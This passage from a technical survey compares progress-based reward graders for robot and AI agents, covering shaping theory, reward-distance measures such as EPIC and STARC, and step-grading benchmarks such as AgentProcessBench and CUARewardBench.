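| RoboReward-8B | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Step counter | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

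TOPReward looks as good as Flora and better than RoboMeter on VOC alone. But if its correlation in the forward half was close to its VOC, its correlation in the backward half must have been around −0.43, so its scores mostly kept rising while the robot appeared to undo its work. RoboMeter handles the reversal well but misjudges progress when a scene recurs. GPT-6.1 Sol does well on all three tests, though its prompt included instructions to keep credit for completed work and to lower its estimate after a regression.

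A reversed video only approximates a real setback. When a robot drops a cup, the cup falls, and the robot doesn't retrace its movements. Liu, Du and colleagues also recorded real errors, followed by a successful recovery, a failed recovery or no attempt at one. A grader passed a run only if its score moved in the right direction at every stage. Near-perfect results on reversed videos did not carry over to these runs. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33% of them, and no grader passed more than 39%.

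### A reference that can fall

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* provides a dataset with real setbacks, called ReSTEP, and a grader called REMORA. ReSTEP contains 3,156 episodes in which a robot either handles parcels or scans and stores medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the frames in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Mistakes occur in 263 episodes, but the robot always recovers, and every episode ends in success.

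The reference gives each stage a fixed share of the progress, based on how long the stage takes in episodes without mistakes. Progress rises evenly within a stage until an error begins. During an error of *L* frames, it falls in each frame by

β = min(α, *v*/*L*),

where α is the rate at which it was rising and *v* is its value when the error began. After the error, it rises at whatever constant rate brings it to the stage's usual final value on time, unless another error interrupts it.

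Suppose a stage covers progress from 0.2 to 0.5 and lasts 300 frames, so progress rises by 0.001 per frame. An error begins at frame 150, when progress is 0.35, and lasts 50 frames. During the error, progress falls by 0.001 per frame to 0.30. It then rises by 0.002 per frame to reach 0.5 in the remaining 100 frames.

The size of the fall thus depends on how long the error lasts and how fast progress was rising, not on how much work the robot lost. A dropped bottle lowers the reference as much as a fumble that lasts equally long. The reference also still closely follows elapsed time. In the example, the error takes up a sixth of the stage, yet a step counter has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the reference. Across the dataset, errors take up less than 2% of the frames with stage labels.

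REMORA assigns a probability to each of 201 progress values and outputs the peak closest to its previous estimate. This prevents jumps between two stages that look alike, but still lets the estimate fall. Replacing that peak with the median of the same probabilities raised the mean absolute error on the bottle task from 0.033 to 0.060. The main comparison was with SARM, an earlier grader trained on the same reference.

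| Task | Test episodes with mistakes | Grader | MAE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | 25 of 120 | REMORA | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| Bottles | 25 of 120 | SARM | 0.035 | 0.978 |

REMORA is better by both measures on parcels, but that test set contains only one mistake, so the result is almost no evidence of how well either method scores setbacks. On bottles, REMORA has a slightly smaller error, while SARM orders the frames better. SARM's scores also jitter about three times as much from frame to frame, which would matter if a program used the changes in score as rewards. These averages cover whole episodes, so a grader could miss many of the mistakes and still do well. An average over the marked mistakes alone would be a better test.

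### Pooled and within-run correlation

Pooling can also raise a correlation, as it did for Wu and colleagues' graders, because it brings in the differences between runs. Suppose one run has reference scores of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and another has 0, 0.1 and 0.2. A grader outputs 0.9 throughout the first run and 0.2 throughout the second. The Pearson correlation across all six pairs is 0.94, although the grader's scores carry no information about progress within either run. The correlation is high because 88% of the variance in the reference scores lies between the runs, so a grader that gives every step its run's average can reach √0.88, or 0.94.

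The next table adds two other graders for the same pair of runs.

| Scores, better run | Scores, worse run | Pooled | Within each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.94 | undefined |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.85 | −1.00 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | −0.49 | 1.00 |

The grader in the second row orders the steps of both runs exactly backwards, yet its pooled correlation is still 0.85. If its scores were used to reward individual steps, they would penalize all progress. The grader in the last row tracks progress within each run perfectly but gives the worse run the higher final score, so a program that used it to choose between the two runs would keep the worse one. Averaging the correlations within each run, as Zhang, Qian and colleagues do for ProgressLM, reveals the second-row grader's error but not the last-row grader's.

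Between-run accuracy matters when a program chooses the best of several attempts, filters recordings for training, or gives a single reward at the end of each run. These uses need final scores that put attempts at the same task in the right order. Between-run accuracy should therefore be measured within one task, since a grader can otherwise do well just by giving higher scores to attempts at easier tasks. Within-run accuracy matters when the program rewards individual steps or has to detect a setback in time to correct it.

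Liang and colleagues found that accuracy in detecting falls in progress and accuracy in scoring final outcomes don't always go together. RoboReward, which grades runs from 1 to 5, detected only 4% of falls in progress, the lowest share of any specialised grader. Yet the 10% of runs with its highest final scores contained about twice the usual share of fully completed runs. Liu, Du and colleagues found that RoboReward scored a successful run above a failed one in only 28% of pairs, but they counted ties as errors, and ties are common with five grades. VLAC-Cut showed the opposite pattern. It had the best F1 for falls among specialised graders that use one camera, though it detected only 27% of them. But among runs that failed because the robot's motion had no effect or because the robot violated part of the instruction, at least half got a final score as high as the median completed run's.

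## How can two rewards be compared when they pay at different moments?

A reference may reward the agent only when it completes a subtask, while a model rewards the agent along the way. The two rewards can look very different when compared step by step, even if they favour exactly the same behaviour.

In a simple example, an agent starts on square 1 of a corridor with squares numbered 1 to 5. It moves one square forward or back at each step and finishes on square 5. A reward counts the same however late it comes. The reference reward gives 1 for the last move, onto square 5. A second reward is the reference plus the change in square number at each step, and a third is the reference plus five times that change.

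| Move | Reference | Adds the change | Adds five times the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 4→5 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2→1, 3→2, 4→3 | 0 | −1 | −5 |

Over these seven moves, the second reward has a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the reference, and the third has 0.41. Yet a run that finishes always totals 1, 5 or 21, depending on the reward, however often the agent turns back, because each backward move subtracts exactly what the agent gains by walking forward again. The low correlation reflects only when the rewards are given.

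### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are harmless in this way. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. For a step from state *s* to state *s′* by action *a*, the extra reward is

*F*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which the training objective multiplies a reward for each step of delay. In the corridor, γ is 1 and Φ is the square number, or five times that.

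Over a run of *N* steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

γᴺΦ(*s*_N) − Φ(*s*₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(*s*₀), because it has not acted yet. The other term shrinks to zero if the run never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded. Every policy's expected total then changes by the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless one assumes more about the environment.

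Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, illustrates the danger with a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Basing the reward on a potential prevents this, because riding back subtracts as much reward as riding out added.

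The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget. If training uses γ = 0.99 but the program's reward is the plain difference Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), an agent that gains 0.25 for picking up the key and loses 0.25 for dropping it at the next step ends up with a net discounted reward of 0.25 − 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.0025. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its model-written rewards omit this factor and include other terms, such as penalties for stagnation, so they are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

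### What happens when a run stops

Most runs end, and then the term γᴺΦ(*s*_N) remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it prefers the ending with the lower true reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99.

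The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including at a time limit. A state where one run stops can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Setting only the last shaping reward to zero, as Grześ suggested earlier, doesn't work, because the potentials one step before the end can differ in the same way.

In the corridor, subtracting 5 from every square number makes the potential zero at the goal without changing any rewards. If a time limit stops the agent on square 3, where the potential is now −2, the program must use 0 instead. With this rule, the potential can even decrease as the agent approaches the goal. If the added term is minus five times the change in square number, the correlation with the reference is −0.29, but every finished run still totals one point more than every failed run.

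With this rule, however, all runs that miss the goal have the same total when γ is 1, as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out. Suppose the potential is the reference progress in the key-and-door task. An agent that unlocks the door has collected 0.5 by then, but if it gets no further, the program subtracts that 0.5 at the time limit. The shaping can still help an algorithm that learns from individual steps, but one that compares only the totals of whole runs learns nothing from it.

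Some designers therefore give up the guarantee on purpose. *Tev* (2026) rewards the change in a progress score that is 1 exactly when the task's verifier passes, and lets failed runs keep their partial credit. Any passing run then scores above any failing run, but a policy that never passes can still earn more on average than one that sometimes does. For example, a policy that always reaches 0.9 without passing averages 0.9, while one that passes half the time and otherwise scores 0 averages 0.5.

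### EPIC: removing the shaping before comparing

One way to compare two rewards despite shaping is to train an agent on each, but this takes a lot of computation and can miss errors. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The trained agent goes to A, so the error doesn't show until the agent is in an environment where A is out of reach.

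Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the rewards directly, in two steps. The first converts each reward *R* into a canonical form

*C*(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[γ*R*(*s′*, *A*, *S′*) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S′*) − γ*R*(*S*, *A*, *S′*)].

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states *S* and *S′* and actions *A*. The formula adds the average reward for jumping from the new state to a random one, subtracts the same average for the old state, and subtracts an overall average. If shaping has raised the potential of the new state, the reward for arriving there is higher, but the average reward for leaving is lower by the same amount, so the two changes cancel.

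For example, with γ = 1 and every square equally likely, the reference gives the move from square 4 to square 5 a reward of 1. Under the reference, random jumps average 0 from square 5, 0.2 from square 4, and 0.04 overall, so the move's canonical reward is 1 + 0 − 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.76. The second reward gives the move 2, and the corresponding averages are −2, −0.8 and 0.04. Its canonical reward is therefore also 2 − 2 + 0.8 − 0.04 = 0.76, and the two canonical rewards match on the other moves too.

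The second step takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance,

*D* = √((1 − ρ)/2),

which runs from 0 for rewards that agree to 1 for opposites. Without the canonical form, the second and third corridor rewards would be at distances of 0.45 and 0.54 from the reference. With it, both distances are 0. EPIC ignores potential-based shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and the addition of a constant, and none of these changes the best policies in the discounted, never-ending tasks that Gleave and colleagues assume.

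They also proved an upper bound on the regret, which is the true reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward function. The bound is the distance times 16*K*‖*R*‖/(1 − γ), where ‖*R*‖ is the size of the true reward and *K* measures how poorly the sample covers the transitions that the best policies use. With five states, two actions and a uniform sample, *K* can be as high as 50. At γ = 0.9 the distance is then multiplied by 8,000‖*R*‖, so the bound is informative only when the distance is tiny. A large distance does not show that the policy will be bad.

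### Impossible moves, and two repairs

The canonical form needs a reward for every pair of states, possible or not. The corridor has 25 such pairs, only seven of which are moves the agent can make. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that a learned reward is unreliable on the other 18. The training data for a household robot's reward model, for instance, contains no examples of the robot teleporting across a room. If the second corridor reward is right on the seven real moves but outputs 0 on the other 18, its canonical form no longer matches the reference's. The correlation between them is 0.72, and the distance is 0.37 instead of 0.

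Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) draws the random next states from a model of the environment instead:

*C*_T(*R*)(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[γ*R*(*s′*, *A*, *S″*) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S′*) − γ*R*(*S′*, *A*, *S″*)],

where *S′* is a state that can follow *s*, and *S″* one that can follow *s′*. The last term still produces some impossible moves. For the move from square 2 to square 3, it includes a jump from 1 to 4. But such jumps stay close to real ones, and in simulations of several moving agents and of a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

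*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) found further gaps in EPIC and DARD. Neither measure treats two rewards as equivalent when they differ only in how they divide the same expected value between an action's possible outcomes. For example, if a grasp succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same expected value as a reward of 0.5 for every attempt. DARD also has no regret bound, and EPIC's bound covers only optimal policies, while real training usually stops short of the optimum.

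STARC stands for standardised reward comparison, and it names a family of distances. One member replaces each reward with

*c*(*R*)(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *S′*) − *V*^π(*s*) + γ*V*^π(*S′*)],

where *V*^π(*s*) is the expected discounted reward from state *s* under some fixed policy π. This is the action's advantage under π. The method then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and a policy that always moves forward, each forward move gets 0 and the three backward moves get about −0.15, −0.17 and −0.19, with or without shaping.

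Skalse and colleagues proved that STARC distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, so a large distance means that optimising the wrong reward could do harm. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance can give a lower bound in arbitrary environments, since an environment may ignore the agent's actions. STARC avoids this objection because it applies to one environment at a time, so a small distance in one environment guarantees nothing in another.

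A computer can find these values exactly only in a small environment. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) argue in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that estimating them can take about as much work as learning a policy, the step that comparing rewards directly was meant to avoid. They also call STARC's empirical advantage over EPIC and DARD marginal, whereas Skalse and colleagues say STARC's correlation with regret can be much tighter.

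Nyanhongo and colleagues study reward comparison when the data contain few of the possible transitions. A grid of 10 by 10 squares has at least 10,000 combinations of a starting square, an action and a destination, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400. EPIC and DARD both average over transitions that are missing from such data. Their measure, Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance, adds further averages to the canonical form to reduce its sensitivity to these gaps. In tests from grid worlds to StarCraft II, it was better at recognising rewards that came from the same agent. Checking a grader against an oracle is a different task, so this result only indirectly supports using the measure here.

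### Comparing whole runs of a text agent

For an agent that shops on a website, EPIC would require a reward for jumping straight from the home page to a completed order. DARD would need a model that predicts how the site responds, and STARC would need the expected reward from every page. The page is also often only part of the state. Whether "add to cart" is progress depends on what is already in the cart and what the user said earlier in the conversation.

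The state can be defined as the complete record of the run so far. No record recurs, and only one sequence of steps leads to each, so averaging over random pairs of states makes little sense. But this definition also allows a simpler comparison. Let γ be 1, and let Φ of a record be the sum of the differences between the two rewards up to that point. Each step's difference is then a change in Φ, whatever the two rewards are. The only remaining condition is that Φ must have the same value at the end of every run from a given start. So if the totals of the two rewards differ by the same constant on all complete runs of a task, the rewards favour the same policies.

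One can compare two rewards that pay at different moments by checking whether they rank the same runs in the same order. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, do this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which is Kendall's tau-b between a person's ranking of runs and the ranking by total discounted reward. A reference reward's ranking can replace the person's. They proved that, for runs without an end, potential-based shaping leaves the ranking unchanged only if the runs share a distribution of starting states, so runs of different tasks should be ranked separately. In a study with 11 practitioners, those with access to the coefficient chose rewards that trained good policies 41% more often.

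The treatment of the last state also matters here for runs that end. The table gives the totals for four runs in the corridor. "Corrected" means that the potential is the square number minus 5 and that the program sets it to 0 wherever a run stops.

| Run | Reference | Adds the change | Adds the change, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to square 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Turns back twice, then finishes | 1 | 5 | 5 |
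| Stops on square 4 at the time limit | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Stops on square 1 at the time limit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The uncorrected reward has a tau-b of 0.89 with the reference because it ranks the third run above the fourth, while the reference ties them. The corrected reward has a tau-b of 1. Whether the lower figure is a fault depends on whether the designer wants to give partial credit.

Total rewards don't show which steps a grader misjudged. Where rollouts are possible, though, a researcher can start several from the same point in the middle of a run and rank them under both rewards. This requires more runs but tests the reward near the steps of interest.

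### When is it safe to reward the change in a model's score?

Hounwanou and colleagues use a language model's progress score for the current subgoal *g* as the potential. They set Φ(*s*, *g*) = *c* × score, where *c* is a constant, and add γΦ(*s′*, *g*) − Φ(*s*, *g*) to the reward. They state that the guarantee holds for any bounded Φ, even if the score is inaccurate.

Their evidence is a proof and a calculation for a task with three states. The best policy is worth 0.90 without shaping, and it remained best under all four potentials they tried, including one 10 to 20 times as large as the reward. They did not test the shaping in training. In their key-and-door trial, they set *c* to 0 because scoring every step on an ordinary processor would have taken weeks.

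The proof assumes that a run never ends, but the calculation stops at the goal. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the value should fall by 1, to −0.10. Hounwanou and colleagues report 0.71, because 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 is left over from the final state. This leftover term did no harm because there was only one possible ending, but many text agents decide when to submit their work. Suppose *c* is 5, γ is 1 and the score starts at 0. If the model scores a wrong submission at 0.9 and a correct one at 0.4, the wrong one gets the higher total, 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 against 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. Setting the final potential to zero removes the problem.

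A second gap appears when the subgoal changes. The formula uses the old subgoal in both terms, so the potentials on either side of a switch do not cancel. Suppose *c* and γ are both 1. An agent next to the key has a score of 0.7 for "pick up the key", and picking it up raises the score to 1, for a reward of 0.3. The subgoal then changes to "unlock the door", which has a score of 0.2. The agent drops the key, and this score falls to 0.1, for a reward of −0.1. If the planner restores the first subgoal, the agent is back where it started with a net reward of 0.2, and it can repeat the loop.

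Using the new subgoal in the first term, γΦ(*s′*, *g′*) − Φ(*s*, *g*), makes the potentials cancel across steps but gives a reward of 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 for picking up the key. This is harmless in theory but probably a poor guide in practice. A better potential also counts finished subtasks. With four subtasks, it would be (0 + 0.7)/4 before the pickup and (1 + 0.2)/4 after it, for a reward of 0.125.

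Random errors in the model's scores cancel over a run, as with any other potential, if the program queries the model once per state and uses that score both for arriving and for leaving. If it queries the model separately for arriving and leaving, the errors cancel only on average, and only if both queries are the same. There is no guarantee of cancellation if the model directly outputs the change between two observations, since its outputs around a loop need not sum to zero.

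*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on all states visited so far, as long as both terms use the history. The highest score so far is such a potential, so an agent cannot exploit Yong and colleagues' rule, which rewards only new highs, by going back and forth. The agent needs access to the same history, which a text agent usually has in its context.

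Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, allow a potential to depend on almost anything but require that the extra reward at a step not depend on later actions. A grader that reads the finished run before scoring each step violates this, because later actions can then change even the opening state's potential, Φ(*s*₀). Suppose *c* is 5, and with hindsight the grader scores the opening state at 0.4 in successful runs and 0.1 in failed ones. With a final potential of zero, a successful run totals 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1 and a failed run totals 0 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.5, so the agent gets more reward by failing.

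Sources disagree about whether the guarantee holds when the grader changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that it does, while *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential changes together with the policy. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the difference to the conditions of a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko. The extra reward must be γΦₖ₊₁(*s′*) − Φₖ(*s*), where each potential is the one in use when the agent was in that state. A potential that changes on a schedule fixed in advance meets the conditions, but one that depends on the learner's own weights, as a self-score does, gives at best a guarantee about the combined system of agent and environment, not about the original task.

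Many algorithms reuse stored steps. If a program updates the score for arriving but keeps the old score for leaving, the two scores no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma notes that recomputing both with the current grader restores the potential form, though the agent then gets a slightly different reward after every update. Freezing the grader is the simplest safe choice.

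## How well do models grade the steps of another agent's run?

After reading an agent's run, people can label each step with a verdict on the action, without using a numerical scale. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected such verdicts for 8,509 steps across 1,000 runs by agents that work with text and tools. They then tested 20 language models as graders by comparing their verdicts with the human ones.

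### How people labelled the runs

The 200 tasks come from four older benchmarks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA questions require research on the web and in files. BFCL tests sequences of tool calls, and in τ²-Bench the agent serves a simulated customer under a company's rules. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted every task. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool calls in it.

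A step is helpful (+1) if it is correct and advances the task, for example by ruling out a possibility. It is neutral (0) if it is reasonable but changes little, as when the agent opens a valid link that returns an error page. It is harmful (−1) if the agent misreads a result, breaks a rule or repeats a failed action unchanged.

After an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it is also labelled harmful, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. In one run, a customer-service agent accepts a customer's claim without looking it up, so any action that relies on the claim is labelled harmful, even if the agent carries it out flawlessly. Under this rule, annotators don't have to decide how much credit to give a correct step that rests on a false premise. But one judgement can determine the labels of ten steps, so the 8,509 labels represent far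 fewer independent judgements.

Two people independently labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed on a label.

The annotators could see the official solutions and labels from three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Seeing the models' labels might have anchored the annotators' judgements, pulling them towards the models' answers. Two of the three models were also among the graders tested, so anchoring would have raised those two models' scores. The final labels match those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, which shows that the annotators often overruled the models. A separate group also relabelled 100 runs without seeing any model's labels, and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps.

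Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made the annotators' work easier without biasing it. The drop in agreement from 89.1% to 84.1% is consistent with that conclusion, but also with bias, because annotators swayed by the same suggestions would agree with each other more than with outsiders. A better test would be whether the new labels match the three models less often than the old labels do.

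### Step accuracy and first-error accuracy

Step accuracy is the share of all steps that the grader labels as the annotators did. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the grader and the annotators identify the same step as the first harmful one. A run also counts as correct if neither finds a harmful step.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 10 and never corrects it. The annotators label the first three steps helpful and the other seven harmful. A grader that labels step 4 helpful and every later step harmful gets nine of the ten labels right but places the first error one step late. Another grader labels step 4 harmful but steps 5 to 10 helpful, as if the agent had recovered, so it finds the first error but gets only four labels right.

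The models tested were current in early 2026. The table shows some of the results in per cent. Its first row was calculated from the published shares of helpful steps. "Reasoning" means that the model worked through the problem at length before answering.

| Grader | HotpotQA | GAIA | BFCL | τ²-Bench | All steps | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "helpful" | 53 | 38 | 77 | 66 | 63 | at least 20 |
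| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 75.8 | 79.7 | 81.8 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 65.8 |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 70.6 | 66.6 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 71.4 | 69.3 | 71.6 | 80.4 | 74.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 70.0 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.3 | 36.6 | 64.6 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 42.1 |

About 63% of all steps are helpful, 32% harmful and 5% neutral, so labelling every step helpful would be about 63% accurate. Eight of the 20 models score lower than that. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, makes half as many mistakes overall as this constant answer. It makes two thirds fewer mistakes than the constant answer on GAIA but only about a fifth fewer on BFCL, where just three of the 20 models beat the constant answer.

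For first errors, the constant answer's score equals the share of runs with no harmful step. That share is at least about 20% (200 of the 1,000 runs), because the successful runs contain so few harmful steps. It is probably much higher, because harmful steps cluster within runs when they carry forward. Most of the small models score near 40%, which may therefore reflect little skill.

The best grader scored 81.6%, close to the 84.1% that people reached without the models' suggestions, although the human figure comes from only 100 runs. Reasoning usually helped, raising Qwen3-8B's step accuracy from 57.1% to 63.2%, for example. But GPT-5.2 Chat did better than the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, which scored 71.0%.

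### A bias towards "helpful"

Fan and colleagues examined the mistakes of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B and found that both answered "helpful" too often, Qwen3-30B more so than Gemini. This barely lowers step accuracy because most steps are helpful, but a reward based on these answers gives the agent credit for mistakes.

Neutral steps were the hardest to recognise, and both models mostly mistook them for helpful ones. Whether a search was useful often depends on what the agent does with the result, but the prompt tells graders to judge each step only by what was known at the time. Even if the best grader had got every neutral step wrong, those steps would account for only about 5 of its 18 percentage points of error. The other 13 would come from steps that people considered clearly helpful or clearly harmful.

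In some of those mistakes, the grader overlooks a problem, such as a small factual error in a long text or the agent repeating a failed action. In others, the grader invents a requirement and rejects a correct step.

Even with perfect labels, a reward equal to the average step label would favour giving up. The agent based on Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five but a relatively high share of helpful steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had less time to make mistakes.

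Training can make graders more accurate. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the runs, using step accuracy as the reward, and its accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) tests a method that needs no step labels, because it rewards the grader only for a correct verdict on the whole run. This raised first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench by 5.4 points for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, 4.5 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning and 2.5 for a version of Qwen3-4B without it. The gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics, where checking the final answer usually means checking each line. An agent may fail because it left out a necessary action, and then no single step is clearly wrong.

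### Choosing among several runs

Step labels can also help a program choose the best of several attempts. Fan and colleagues tested this on a set of GAIA questions, with eight attempts at each. At least one attempt was right for 77.4% of the questions, so no selection method could score higher. A majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no grader, scored 49.1%.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly under each of four rules for choosing a run. One rule takes the first run that the grader judges successful. Two others take the run with the most helpful steps or the highest share of helpful steps, regardless of that verdict. The last uses the step labels to choose among the runs judged successful.

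| Grader | Verdict on the run | Number of helpful steps | Share of helpful steps | Verdict, then steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 58.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 56.6 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 37.7 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 35.9 | 45.3 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 47.2 | 43.4 |

Every figure is a multiple of 1/53, so the test evidently had 53 questions, each worth 1.9 points. Adding step labels to the verdict improved all five graders' scores, by one to eight questions. The best combination answered 34 questions correctly, eight more than the majority vote and seven fewer than the ceiling. Counting helpful steps was always worse than using their share, probably because a count favours long runs.

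More accurate labels did not guarantee better choices. On GAIA, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning labelled 73.8% of steps correctly and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning labelled 60.2%, yet DeepSeek's labels led to three more correct answers. That difference could be due to chance, but Gemini's lead of almost 14 points in step accuracy brought no visible benefit.

When the graders in the same test judged each step independently, without the carry-forward rule, the last rule's score fell from 64.2% to 50.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning and from 58.5% to 52.8% for Gemini, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning. Only the first change, a loss of seven questions, is large for a test of this size. The carry-forward rule makes a run's share of helpful steps depend on how early the agent went wrong and whether it recovered, which is useful for choosing a run if the grader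 can follow the chain of errors.

Verdicts on whole runs can be similarly useful. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, in which a grader sees two runs of the same task and picks the better one. The paper also tests graders on choosing among four attempts at BFCL tasks. Choosing at random scored 49.3%, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5%. The best grader, Qwen-Plus, reached 55.1%, about half of the possible gain over random choice, while a small Llama model did no better than chance.

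### Steps on a computer screen

Graders of computer-use agents must read screenshots as well as text. *CUARewardBench* (2025) has human labels for 346 actions by seven agents on desktop software. An action is good if it raises the chance of success and bad if it lowers it. The labels therefore concern value, though annotators used their own judgment rather than rollouts to assess it. They looked for good actions that were not obvious and bad actions that seemed reasonable. They mostly left out redundant actions, which they found hard to identify reliably. They labeled 182 actions good, so always answering "good" would be right 53% of the time.

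The first tests, in October 2025, covered seven open models, of which GLM-4.5V scored highest at 67.9%. A year later, *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.7% for GPT-5 and 81.2% for its own method with Qwen3.6-27B. GPT-5 already existed at the time of the first tests, so not all of the rise reflects a year of progress.

Their method divides the run into groups of consecutive actions that share a subgoal, using the agent's written comments. The model judges each action within its group and then judges how much each group contributed to the task. If *a* is the action's score and *g* the group's, both from 0 to 1, the final score is

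*a* × (0.1 + 0.9*g*),

and actions above 0.5 count as good. An efficient action with a score of 0.8 gets 0.66 in a group that also scores 0.8, but only 0.37 in a merely exploratory group that scores 0.4. With the two standard prompts, the same model got 67.3% and 70.8%, so most of the improvement comes from the method. The lead over GPT-5, which used only the standard prompts, is just 12 actions.

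The choice of prompt strongly affects the grader's bias towards positive labels. One prompt shows the grader the run only up to the action in question. With it, GPT-5 recognised 92.3% of the good actions but 61.6% of the bad ones. The other prompt shows the whole run and also asks the grader to look for redundant steps and the first error. With that prompt, GPT-5 recognised 64.8% of the good actions and 86.0% of the bad ones. Overall accuracy differed by less than three points between the two.

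A grader can also abstain. *CUARewardBench* combined three gradings, from two models and two prompts, and kept a verdict only if all three agreed. Of the verdicts it kept, 81.7% of the "good" ones and 85.1% of the "bad" ones were correct, although the models were much less accurate alone. But by the published figures, the three gradings agreed on only about 45% of the actions, and on fewer of the bad ones than of the good ones.

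Shang and colleagues attribute 27 of their own method's 65 mistakes to poor knowledge of the software, such as not knowing the right menu. Another 15 were misreadings of the screen or an interaction. In one case, the grader judged an email dated 3/1/2024 to be newer than one dated 12/1/2024 and gave full marks for opening the wrong one.

CUARewardBench has almost as many bad actions as good ones, but errors are rarer in ordinary runs. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) labels every step of the runs in CUAStepBench, which covers 278 tasks in 177 applications. About 500 of the 5,634 steps are errors, so a grader that never reports an error is right 91% of the time. Researchers therefore report F1 for finding errors instead of accuracy. A grader that always reports an error gets an F1 of 16%.

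| Grader | Reported errors that are real | Errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
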